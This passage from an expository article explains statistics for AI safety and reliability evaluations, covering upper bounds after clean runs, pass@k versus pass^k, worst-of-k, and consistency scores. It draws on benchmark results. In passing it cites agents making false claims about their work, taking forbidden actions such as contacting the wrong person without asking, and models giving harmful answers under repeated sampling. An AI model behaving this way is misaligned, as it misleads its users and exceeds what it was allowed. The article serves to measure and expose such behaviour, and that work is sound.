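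The recommended alternatives can also be unreliable near zero. If the true rate is 0.05%, the Wilson interval from 300 runs contains it only 86% of the time, because even a single occurrence raises the lower end to 0.06%. The Jeffreys interval's upper end can be too low. It is 0.83% after 300 runs with no occurrences, yet a model with a true rate of 0.9% would produce that result 6.6% of the time. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for claiming that a behaviour is rarer than some limit, since it guarantees at least the stated coverage and its extra width does little harm. The Jeffreys interval is reasonable when the aim is a typical estimate rather than a guarantee.

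Bayesian estimates from a clean result depend heavily on the prior. After 300 clean runs, the average of the updated distribution is 0.17% with the Jeffreys prior and 0.33% with a uniform one. At a million runs a day, those averages imply about 1,700 and 3,300 cases a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because supposedly neutral priors conflict like this, analysts should build a prior from what they know. It also warns that cautious upper limits can cause problems when used in later calculations. This is good advice if evaluators have relevant data, such as results from similar tests. But a developer with a stake in the release could choose a prior that makes almost any clean result look reassuring, so a report should also give the count and the upper limit calculated without a prior.

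Small counts are even weaker evidence for ranking models. If two models with the same rate show a behaviour three times in total over 300 runs each, all three occurrences will come from one model about a quarter of the time. The split would have to be 0 against 6 to pass the usual 5% test. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 runs without the behaviour are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at the 95% level.

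### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't say how much more confident anyone should be that a model is safe. Kaur addresses this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the behaviour has an elevated rate pᵤ. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate pₛ, which is a fraction r of the elevated one, so pₛ = r · pᵤ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing nothing under the elevated rate divided by the chance under the acceptable rate:

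Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the elevated rate a 44% probability. With rates of 1% and 0.5% instead, Λ₀ is 0.07, and that probability should be about 7%.

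The formula also shows how many prompts a given change requires. To multiply the odds by a factor τ or less, evaluators need

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)]

If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, cutting the odds that a model has the elevated rate tenfold takes 458 prompts without the behaviour for an elevated rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. The rule of three seems to require fewer. A model with an elevated rate of 0.1% would produce 2,995 clean runs only 5% of the time, but a model with the acceptable rate of 0.05% would do so only 22% of the time, so the result is only about 4.5 times as likely from the acceptable model.

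Kaur sets τ to 1/(L · O₀), where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily, and O₀ is the odds of the elevated rate before the test. A regulator who considers unsafe deployment 100 times worse than delay and starts from even odds would need the test to cut those odds a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 clean runs when the elevated rate is 0.1%.

Every budget therefore limits how far a single result can shift the odds. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling, and takes 100,000 prompts as the largest practical budget. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, even a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds. Rescoring or regrouping the same results doesn't raise the ceiling.

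Next, Kaur works out what exactly one failure in n prompts would show. The failure itself is 1/r times as likely under the elevated rate, while the other n − 1 prompts still count in the model's favour:

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small rates, the logarithm of Λ₀ is about −npᵤ(1 − r), and the logarithm of Λ₁ is about ln(1/r) − npᵤ(1 − r). The two results carry equal weight in opposite directions when npᵤ(1 − r) is half of ln(1/r). Kaur calls this the crossing rate:

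p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = ½, the crossing rate is about 0.13%. The table converts Kaur's figures from bits into the factors by which each result shifts the odds.

| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
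| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.95 times towards elevated |

Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread. In the top two rows, both results favour the acceptable rate. A model with an elevated rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence for the acceptable rate. A single failure counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points in the opposite direction only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

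### What the argument assumes

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but the practical conclusions depend on the assumptions, including the choice of acceptable and elevated rates. For 520 prompts, the crossing rate rises to about 0.25% if the acceptable rate is a tenth of the elevated one instead of half, and falls to about 0.10% if it is nine-tenths. These changes are modest, but the choice has a much larger effect on the weight of one failure when the behaviour is very rare. One failure then multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by about 1/r, where r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. That factor is about 2 when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one and about 10 when it is a tenth. If the only acceptable rate is zero, as some would say of help with a nerve agent, one genuine failure shows that the model's rate is unacceptable, whatever the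 sample size.

Using only two rates also greatly simplifies what evaluators believe. A model's true rate may be far above the elevated figure or far below the acceptable one, and Λ₀ doesn't account for those possibilities. Evaluators who use Λ₀ should choose the two rates before the test and show how the result changes with other pairs. Otherwise they could choose a pair afterwards that makes a clean result look stronger or weaker.

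The other major assumption is that results are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, as do runs of the same prompt, so the suite contains less information than its size suggests. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. The crossing rate would then be roughly 0.45%, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this conversion as a rough guide only.

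*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that must pass a series of milestones, concludes that a clean record can bound the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of how much progress an agent loses when it fails. An agent that loses all its progress after a failed step is less dangerous than one that can retry from the same point.

A testing method that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can get round the limit on what clean results can show. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model has the elevated risk fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. A campaign that also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones, provides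 far less evidence. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Testers would need a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and they would have to count a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contained, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### What one occurrence proves

One genuine occurrence proves that a behaviour is possible, but no number of clean runs can prove that it is impossible, because a low enough rate above zero would probably have produced the same result. Testers try to reproduce an apparent occurrence because the judge may have flagged it by mistake, the log may have been corrupted or the test environment may have been faulty.

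Kaur expresses this as another likelihood ratio. If a procedure would mistakenly report a reproduced occurrence with probability ε, such a report multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. A clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged. Kaur warns against comparing 1/ε with Λ₀ to claim that a failure is many times stronger evidence than a clean result, because 1/ε is about whether the behaviour can happen at all, while Λ₀ is about which of two rates is right.

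After one occurrence, a behaviour's rate is still almost unknown. If the behaviour appears once in 300 runs, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is more than 200 times the lower end. Reproducing it on the same prompt does little to narrow that interval, because the repeat runs measure the rate only on that prompt.

Testers who stop searching as soon as they find a case face a further bias. If they find it on run N, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/N, but lucky early finds make this estimate far too high on average. For a true rate of 0.1%, 1/N averages about 0.69% over many such searches, nearly seven times the true rate. Testers can avoid this bias by running a fresh batch after the discovery, with its size fixed in advance, and leaving the original case out of the count. The batch has to be large because the margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1.96/√k for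 k occurrences. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about half its value takes around 15 occurrences, and so about 15,000 runs.

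## Combining repeated runs of the same prompt

When a suite runs a prompt n times, it counts the number c of runs that showed the behaviour. An aggregation rule turns this count into a score for the prompt, and the suite usually averages the scores over all prompts. The common rules measure different properties of a batch of k runs. In the table, p is the prompt's elicitation probability and the runs are independent.

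| Rule | Score for one prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | How often the behaviour appears |
| Any-of-k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | The chance that it appears at least once in k runs |
| All-of-k | pᵏ | The chance that it appears in every one of k runs |
| At least j of k | Sum of C(k, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ for i from j to k | The chance that it appears j times or more |
| Majority | At least j of k, where j is the first whole number above k/2 | The chance that it appears in most of the runs |
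| Worst-of-k | Expected lowest score among k runs | How bad the worst of k graded answers is likely to be |

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of k. If runs can only pass or fail, worst-of-k contains the same information as the any-of-k failure rate.

Readers need to know whether a published score counts the good outcome or the bad one. The chance that all k runs are safe is 1 minus the chance that at least one is unsafe, so an all-of-k rate for safe behaviour and an any-of-k rate for unsafe behaviour give the same information.

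### The two-model example under each rule

In the earlier coding-agent example, model A made the false claim in all 20 runs of one prompt, and model B made it once on each of the 20 prompts. The last column shows the average score model B would get from a fresh set of 20 runs per prompt if its true probability of making the claim were 5% on every prompt.

| Rule | Model A | Model B, from its counts | Model B, fresh runs |
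|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any-of-20 | 5% | 100% | 64% |
| At least 2 of 20 | 5% | 0% | 26% |
| Majority of 20 | 5% | 0% | under 0.001% |
| All-of-20 | 5% | 0% | under 0.001% |

Any-of-20 scoring makes model B look twenty times worse than model A, while every rule that requires repetition makes model B look better than model A. Model B scores 100% partly because of how the example's counts were invented. A real model with a 5% rate would make the false claim two or more times on some prompts and never on others.

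Evaluators have to apply the rule to each prompt before averaging. If they averaged first and put the overall 5% into the any-of-20 formula, they would get 64% for both models, which is about 13 times too high for model A.

Majority scoring misses almost all rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, it will appear in at least three of five runs only about once in 100,000 batches. Majority scoring makes sense if the product itself generates several answers and returns the most common one, because users see only that answer. Taking a majority vote among judges on a single transcript is a different method, which reduces judging errors but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

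### Where pass@k and pass^k came from

For successes, evaluators usually call the any-of-k rate pass@k and the all-of-k rate pass^k. The measure behind pass@k comes from programming. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into programs by trying many candidate translations. It succeeded 44.7% of the time with a budget of 100 compilations per program, compared with 25.6% for the top candidate alone. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) uses the same data and defines the measure as the share of problems solved within B attempts per problem.

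Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited Kulal's team with pass@k and gave it a better estimator. The metric measures whether a model can find a solution at all, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples.

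An oracle that can pick out a correct sample can greatly raise the success rate. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token instead solved 44.5%. An attacker who asks a model for dangerous instructions a hundred times has the same difficulty if they can't tell which answer would work. No oracle is needed when an agent deletes a database, because the harm happens whether or not anyone picks out that run.

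The best temperature also depended on k. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a correct one. A suite that reports any-of-k should therefore sample at the temperature users will have, or its score will apply to a different system from the one they use.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) later introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, because a company needs an agent to handle the same kind of request correctly for every customer. Agents handled customer service requests such as returning a water bottle or changing a flight, while a second model played the customer. A program then checked the final database and whether the agent had given the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run but only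 about 25% in all eight runs.

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). Its actual pass^8 was much higher, which shows that it solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. The simulated customer's wording also changed between runs, so the score reflects differences in the conversation as well as the agent's own randomness.

Some evaluators publish only one of pass@k and pass^k. Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, tested coding agents on Microsoft business software and reported the mean and pass^5 but not pass@k. They argue that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds.

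### Estimating the scores from c occurrences in n runs

The simplest way to measure any-of-k is to run each prompt k times and record whether the behaviour appeared. The resulting estimate is noisy, because each prompt contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead took n = 200 samples per problem, with k no larger than 100, and averaged over every possible batch of k samples within the 200.

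Nobody has to list the batches. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices avoid all c occurrences. Similarly, C(c, k) choices contain nothing but occurrences. For one prompt, therefore,

any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

at least j of k = Σ C(c, i) · C(n − c, k − i) / C(n, k), for i from j to k

A term with too few runs to choose from counts as zero. For example, if the behaviour appears in 3 of 10 runs, any-of-2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and all-of-2 is 3/45, or 7%.

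These estimators are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the test. Any k of the n independent runs form a fair batch, so each batch's score is right on average, and so is the average over overlapping batches. Overlapping batches also give a less noisy average than separate ones. If the behaviour appears in 5% of runs, going from 10 runs to 20 reduces the variance of a prompt's any-of-10 score from 0.24 to 0.11 with overlapping batches, but only to 0.12 with two separate batches of ten.

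Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed share c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives estimates that are too low on average. With 20 runs at a true rate of 5%, this estimate of any-of-20 averages 48% instead of 64%. Much of the shortfall comes from prompts where the behaviour happened not to appear, because they score zero and the scores on other prompts aren't high enough to compensate. Estimating all-of-k as (c/n)ᵏ gives results that are too high on average. With two runs at a true rate of 50%, (c/n)² averages 37.5%, although the chance that both runs show the behaviour is 25%.

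Large factorials can overflow a computer's number format, so software multiplies small factors instead:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) · … · (1 − k/n)

This holds when n − c is at least k. Otherwise every batch contains an occurrence and any-of-k is 100%.

No formula can give an unbiased any-of-k score from fewer than k runs. If each run shows the behaviour with probability p, the expected value of any score calculated from n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, but the true any-of-k score, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, has degree k. Evaluators who have 100 runs per prompt and want to estimate the any-of-10,000 score must therefore assume something about how the probabilities are distributed.

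### Why k must be the same

Any-of-k rises with k even if the model never changes:

| Rate per run | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The worse of these models would score 9.6% in a suite that uses ten runs per prompt, and the better one would score 9.5% in a suite that uses 100. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the models were equally safe, even though one misbehaves ten times as often as the other. All-of-k scores instead fall as k increases. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 73% and a pass^8 of 43%.

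Converting between values of k works for a single prompt but not for an average over prompts. An any-of-20 score of 5% could come from one prompt in twenty that always triggers the behaviour, as with model A, or from 20 prompts that each trigger it in about 0.26% of runs. At k = 1,000, the first suite would still score 5%, while the second would score about 92%.

Scores also stop distinguishing between models when k is very large. If one model shows the behaviour in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, the gap between their scores is widest near k = 140, where they score about 75% and 50%. At k = 1,000, both score above 99%.

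Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, and its errors are independent, 18% of clean prompts will have at least one flag in 20 runs and 63% will have one in 100. Requiring two flags in 20 runs cuts false alarms to 1.7% of clean prompts, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs from 64% to 26%. Reviewing every flag is better when the behaviour is rare. The two-flag rule takes less work, but it doesn't help when a judge misreads the same prompt every time.

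### How the rule changes a ranking

For example, *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 45 tasks in which an agent completes an audit spreadsheet from a folder of company records. Each model attempted each task eight times. A run passed only if it met every applicable criterion, about ten per task. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | One run | All of 8 | Any of 8 |
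|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only two passes apart out of 360 on single runs. Over eight runs, Astra solved more tasks than Sol at least once (any-of-8) but fewer every time (all-of-8). GLM-5.2 was far behind Astra on single runs but slightly ahead on all-of-8. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the eleven models on single runs and any-of-8 but tied for third on all-of-8, because it passed the same eight tasks every time and never passed 25 of the others.

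The spread of success rates across tasks explains these reversals. For two runs the relationship is exact. If m is the mean of the success probabilities over all tasks and V is their variance, then

all-of-2 = m² + V

any-of-2 = 2m − m² − V

The all-of-two and any-of-two scores add up to 2m, so at a given mean, a higher score on one means a lower score on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33 on all-of-two and 0.55 on any-of-two, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.29 and 0.58, so Sol's successes were more concentrated in particular tasks. For larger k, the mean no longer fixes the sum, but at a given mean, a wider spread of success rates across tasks still raises all-of-k and lowers any-of-k.

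Because n and k are both 8, the all-of-8 score is the number of tasks, out of 45, that a model passed in every run, so some of the gaps between models are tiny. Sol passed eight tasks every time and Astra passed six. Even if they differed on only two tasks, a 2–0 split would occur by chance half the time. GLM-5.2's seven to Kimi K3's zero is stronger evidence of a difference, since a 7–0 split in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. However, anyone who compares all 55 pairs of models should expect to find a few striking gaps by chance. The models' settings matter more than any of this. GPT-6 Astra, run here at medium reasoning effort, passed 24% of runs at low effort and 71% at maximum.

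Other benchmarks show smaller shifts. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step work in real software products, Kimi K3 led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on any-of-3 (87.6% to 83.0%) but by only 1.2 points on all-of-3 (58.8% to 57.6%). Sun and Hansen ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two agent programs, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Claude Code had the higher mean (68.5% to 65.1%), but Copilot had the higher pass^5 (50.5% to 49.5%), a difference of one task out of 101.

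### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The behaviours in those benchmarks are common, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives results for rare ones. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. They took one deterministic answer per request, at temperature 0, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

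| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the deterministic answers. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. This suggests that Qwen had more requests with a moderately low probability of a harmful answer, which would show up within a few hundred runs, while Llama had more with an even lower probability. A suite with 100 runs per request would have ranked Llama as safer, and one with 10,000 would have ranked Qwen as safer, without a measurement error in either.

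False positives could account for part of these figures. At 10,000 runs, a judge that wrongly flagged one clean answer in 10,000 would record at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests the real error rate is lower. If every flag on its answers were false and the errors fell evenly across requests, the false-positive rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which would explain only 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But a judge can be less accurate on one model's answers than another's, so humans would need to review the flagged answers before anyone relied on the ten-point gap between Llama and Qwen.

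The 74% is also a poor measure of how often Llama gives harmful answers, because a request counts toward it whether one answer in 10,000 was harmful or half of them were. It shows that a refusal on a single try is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing if a user keeps trying. Estimating how many harmful answers users will receive still requires the mean.

### Graded scores, the worst answer and the pass mark

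Some judges give marks instead of a yes or no. Worst-of-k then has its own estimator. Sort the n scores from lowest, s₁, to highest, sₙ. The score sᵢ is the lowest in a batch if the batch contains it and the other k − 1 runs come from the n − i above it, so

worst-of-k = Σ sᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from 1 to n − k + 1

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on nine runs of a prompt and 0.1 on a tenth. Its mean is 0.82, its worst-of-3 (the lowest score in a set of three runs, averaged over all such sets) is 0.66, and its worst-of-10 is 0.1. A model that scores 0.6 every time does worse on the first two measures and much better on the third.

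*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on 60 clinical cases, with ten answers per case. Scores fell steeply as k rose to 10, by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for k up to 3, but only about 0.4 for k = 10. The drops show how far a model's worst answers to medical cases can fall below its average. The ranking is less trustworthy, because several of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT, which came first, and because DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers while also being one of the models tested. With only ten answers per case, the worst-of-10 score for each case also depends on a single answer, so one misjudged answer can decide it.

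More often, evaluators set a pass mark and then apply any-of-k or all-of-k. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents, with three runs per task and a pass mark of 0.75. On the 199 tasks all 14 models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on any-of-3, at 82.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best all-of-3 score, at 70.4%, compared with 57.8% for Gemini.

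The team then moved the pass mark and compared each all-of-3 ranking with the original. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The last column shows this as the number of reversed pairs out of 91.

| Pass mark | Kendall correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs reversed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
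| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Ye and colleagues call the ranking stable near the chosen pass mark, which is fair for the broad order. But changing the mark by 0.05 reversed five pairs, enough to make neighbouring places in the table unreliable. The weights in the score also affect which runs pass. Task completion counts for 80% of the score and recovery from injected errors for 20%. The main runs had no injected errors, so every run got full marks for recovery and could pass with a completion score of only about 0.69.

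*Claw-Eval* also has a safety rule that sets a run's score to zero if the agent takes one forbidden action, such as deleting a scheduled job without permission. In one task the agent must notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang, and writing to any of them without asking breaks the rule. Only three of the 14 models passed all three runs. Any-of-3 scoring defeats much of the rule's purpose, because an agent could email the wrong person in two runs, ask in the third and still pass.

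The same weakness appeared when the team made tool calls fail at random. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 60%, the models' any-of-3 scores hardly moved, while their all-of-3 scores fell by up to 24 points, a drop in reliability that users would notice.

### Choosing a rule for the use

Any-of-k scoring for success is appropriate if users can retry, a person or an automated check can recognise a good result, and a failed attempt does no damage. Here k should be the number of attempts users would really make. A program that must pass tests before anyone uses it meets the last two conditions, but an agent that sends emails does not. The same rule suits tests of whether an attacker could get dangerous help, since attackers can retry too, but k should then be the number of attempts an attacker could make before the provider blocked the account.

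When every run has to be safe, evaluators should report the all-of-k rate for safe behaviour, with k set to a realistic number of tasks. If an assistant handles 50 tasks a week for one user, k = 50 gives the chance of a week without an incident. If 1% of tasks cause an incident, that chance is about 61%, which most people will find easier to interpret than the 1% rate.

When a single instance of a behaviour would be disastrous, one confirmed occurrence anywhere in the suite should count as a failure, however many other runs are clean. Evaluators need to fix the number of runs in advance; otherwise, developers who test more thoroughly are at a disadvantage because they are more likely to find a case. A clean result should be reported with the upper limit on the behaviour's rate, and for graded harms, worst-of-k can show how close the model came to failing. At deployment scale, any-of-k is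 close to 100% for almost any rate above zero, so the mean is more useful there.

These uses often overlap in one product, and evaluators can't foresee all of them. They should publish c and n for every prompt along with the headline score, so that others can apply any of the pass-or-fail rules for any k up to n. For graded results, they should publish the individual scores.

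## Measuring consistency apart from frequency

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose both solve 60% of their tasks. The first solves the same tasks every time and fails the rest, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The second has a 60% chance of solving any task, so its users can't predict which ones will succeed. Pass^k distinguishes these two agents, but it also rises when an agent becomes more capable, so a higher pass^k doesn't necessarily mean that repeated runs agree more often. Some evaluators therefore report consistency as a separate score.

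### Outcomes, steps and costs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define consistency scores for an agent's results, the steps it takes and the resources it uses. For results, they run each of T tasks several times, take the share p̂ₜ of runs that succeed on task t, and compute

C_out = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which gives a score of 0.04. With enough runs, the first agent above would score 1 and the second would also score 0.04.

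This is agreement on a different scale. Two runs on a task with success probability p give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². The formula is too generous when there are few runs. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Evaluators can remove this bias by counting the pairs of runs that agree. If c of n runs succeed,

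agreement = [C(c, 2) + C(n − c, 2)] / C(n, 2)

Two scores measure how consistent an agent's steps are. The first compares how often each type of action appears in two runs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The second compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Both scores are 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs. If a coding agent reads, edits and tests in one run but tests, reads and edits in the next, it scores 1 for action types. Two changes turn one sequence of three into the other, so it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order.

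For resources such as money, time and API calls (requests to other software), they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, average the result over the types of resource, and take exp(−average). An agent whose use of each resource has a standard deviation of half the mean scores 0.61. They count only successful runs, because otherwise an agent that sometimes gives up early would look erratic in its resource use.

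### What happened as models improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although task accuracy rose substantially.

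Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in different orders. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. The team describes its metrics as independent of accuracy, but C_out is not. If m is the mean success probability over tasks and V is its variance between tasks, then

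C_out = (2m − 1)² + 4V

If an agent has the same success probability on every task, its consistency score is 0 when that probability is 50% and 0.64 when it is 90%. The score is also 0.64 when the probability is 10%, so a weak agent can score well by failing consistently.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, report consistency in a way that exposes this. Their agents search hospital records to answer audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan, and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous. Verdict agreement is the share of cases in which all k runs return the same verdict, and it splits exactly into two parts:

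verdict agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict every time

The second part identifies errors that a retry will not reveal. A hospital that ran the agent three times and trusted a unanimous answer would accept all of them. This split would show whether the smaller models in the reliability study are consistent because they fail repeatedly.

### A stable total can hide many changes

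Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, tested agents on short tasks with web page controls, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. To check stability, they ran several models twice on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Passed in second run | Failed in second run |
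|---|---|---|
| Passed in first run | 122 | 24 |
| Failed in first run | 24 | 108 |

The two runs agreed on 82.7% of tasks, with 43.9% passing both times and 38.8% failing both times. A developer choosing which controls to work on from a single run would have got a noticeably different list depending on the run. Changes in result between runs were most common on medium and hard tasks, particularly those with sliders and dragging.

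The identical totals were partly luck. If each of the 48 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the totals would typically have differed by about seven tasks (√48), or 2.5 percentage points. Guan and colleagues repeated eight combinations of model and control method, and the pass rate changed by at most 1.4 points in any of them.

The spread in total scores can also be used to estimate how many tasks change outcome between repeats. In the repeated programming tests of Bjarnason and colleagues, the score had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 of the 500 tasks. If tasks vary independently, the expected number that change between two repeats is twice the variance of the number solved, so about 110 tasks would change outcome. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference between agents requires about nine repeats of the whole benchmark for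 each agent, and a one-point difference requires 36.

How an evaluator measures resource use also affects how stable an agent appears. In the *ComponentBench* repeats, the average number of actions in successful runs changed by at most 0.4, while the average time changed by up to 11 seconds. Time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are, so action counts are the better measure of the agent itself.

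### Paired tests

Comparing results on the same tasks before and after a change is more informative than comparing two averages. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) uses two such tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% every time, so roughly 42% of the tasks had mixed results.

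McNemar's test looks at tasks that the agent solves in every run. Let g be the number of tasks that gain this status after a change and l the number that lose it. The statistic is

χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

and a value above 3.84 passes the usual 5% test. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses smaller changes too. It takes the change in each task's number of successes, ranks the nonzero changes by size, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. A task that goes from one success in three runs to two counts here but not in McNemar's test.

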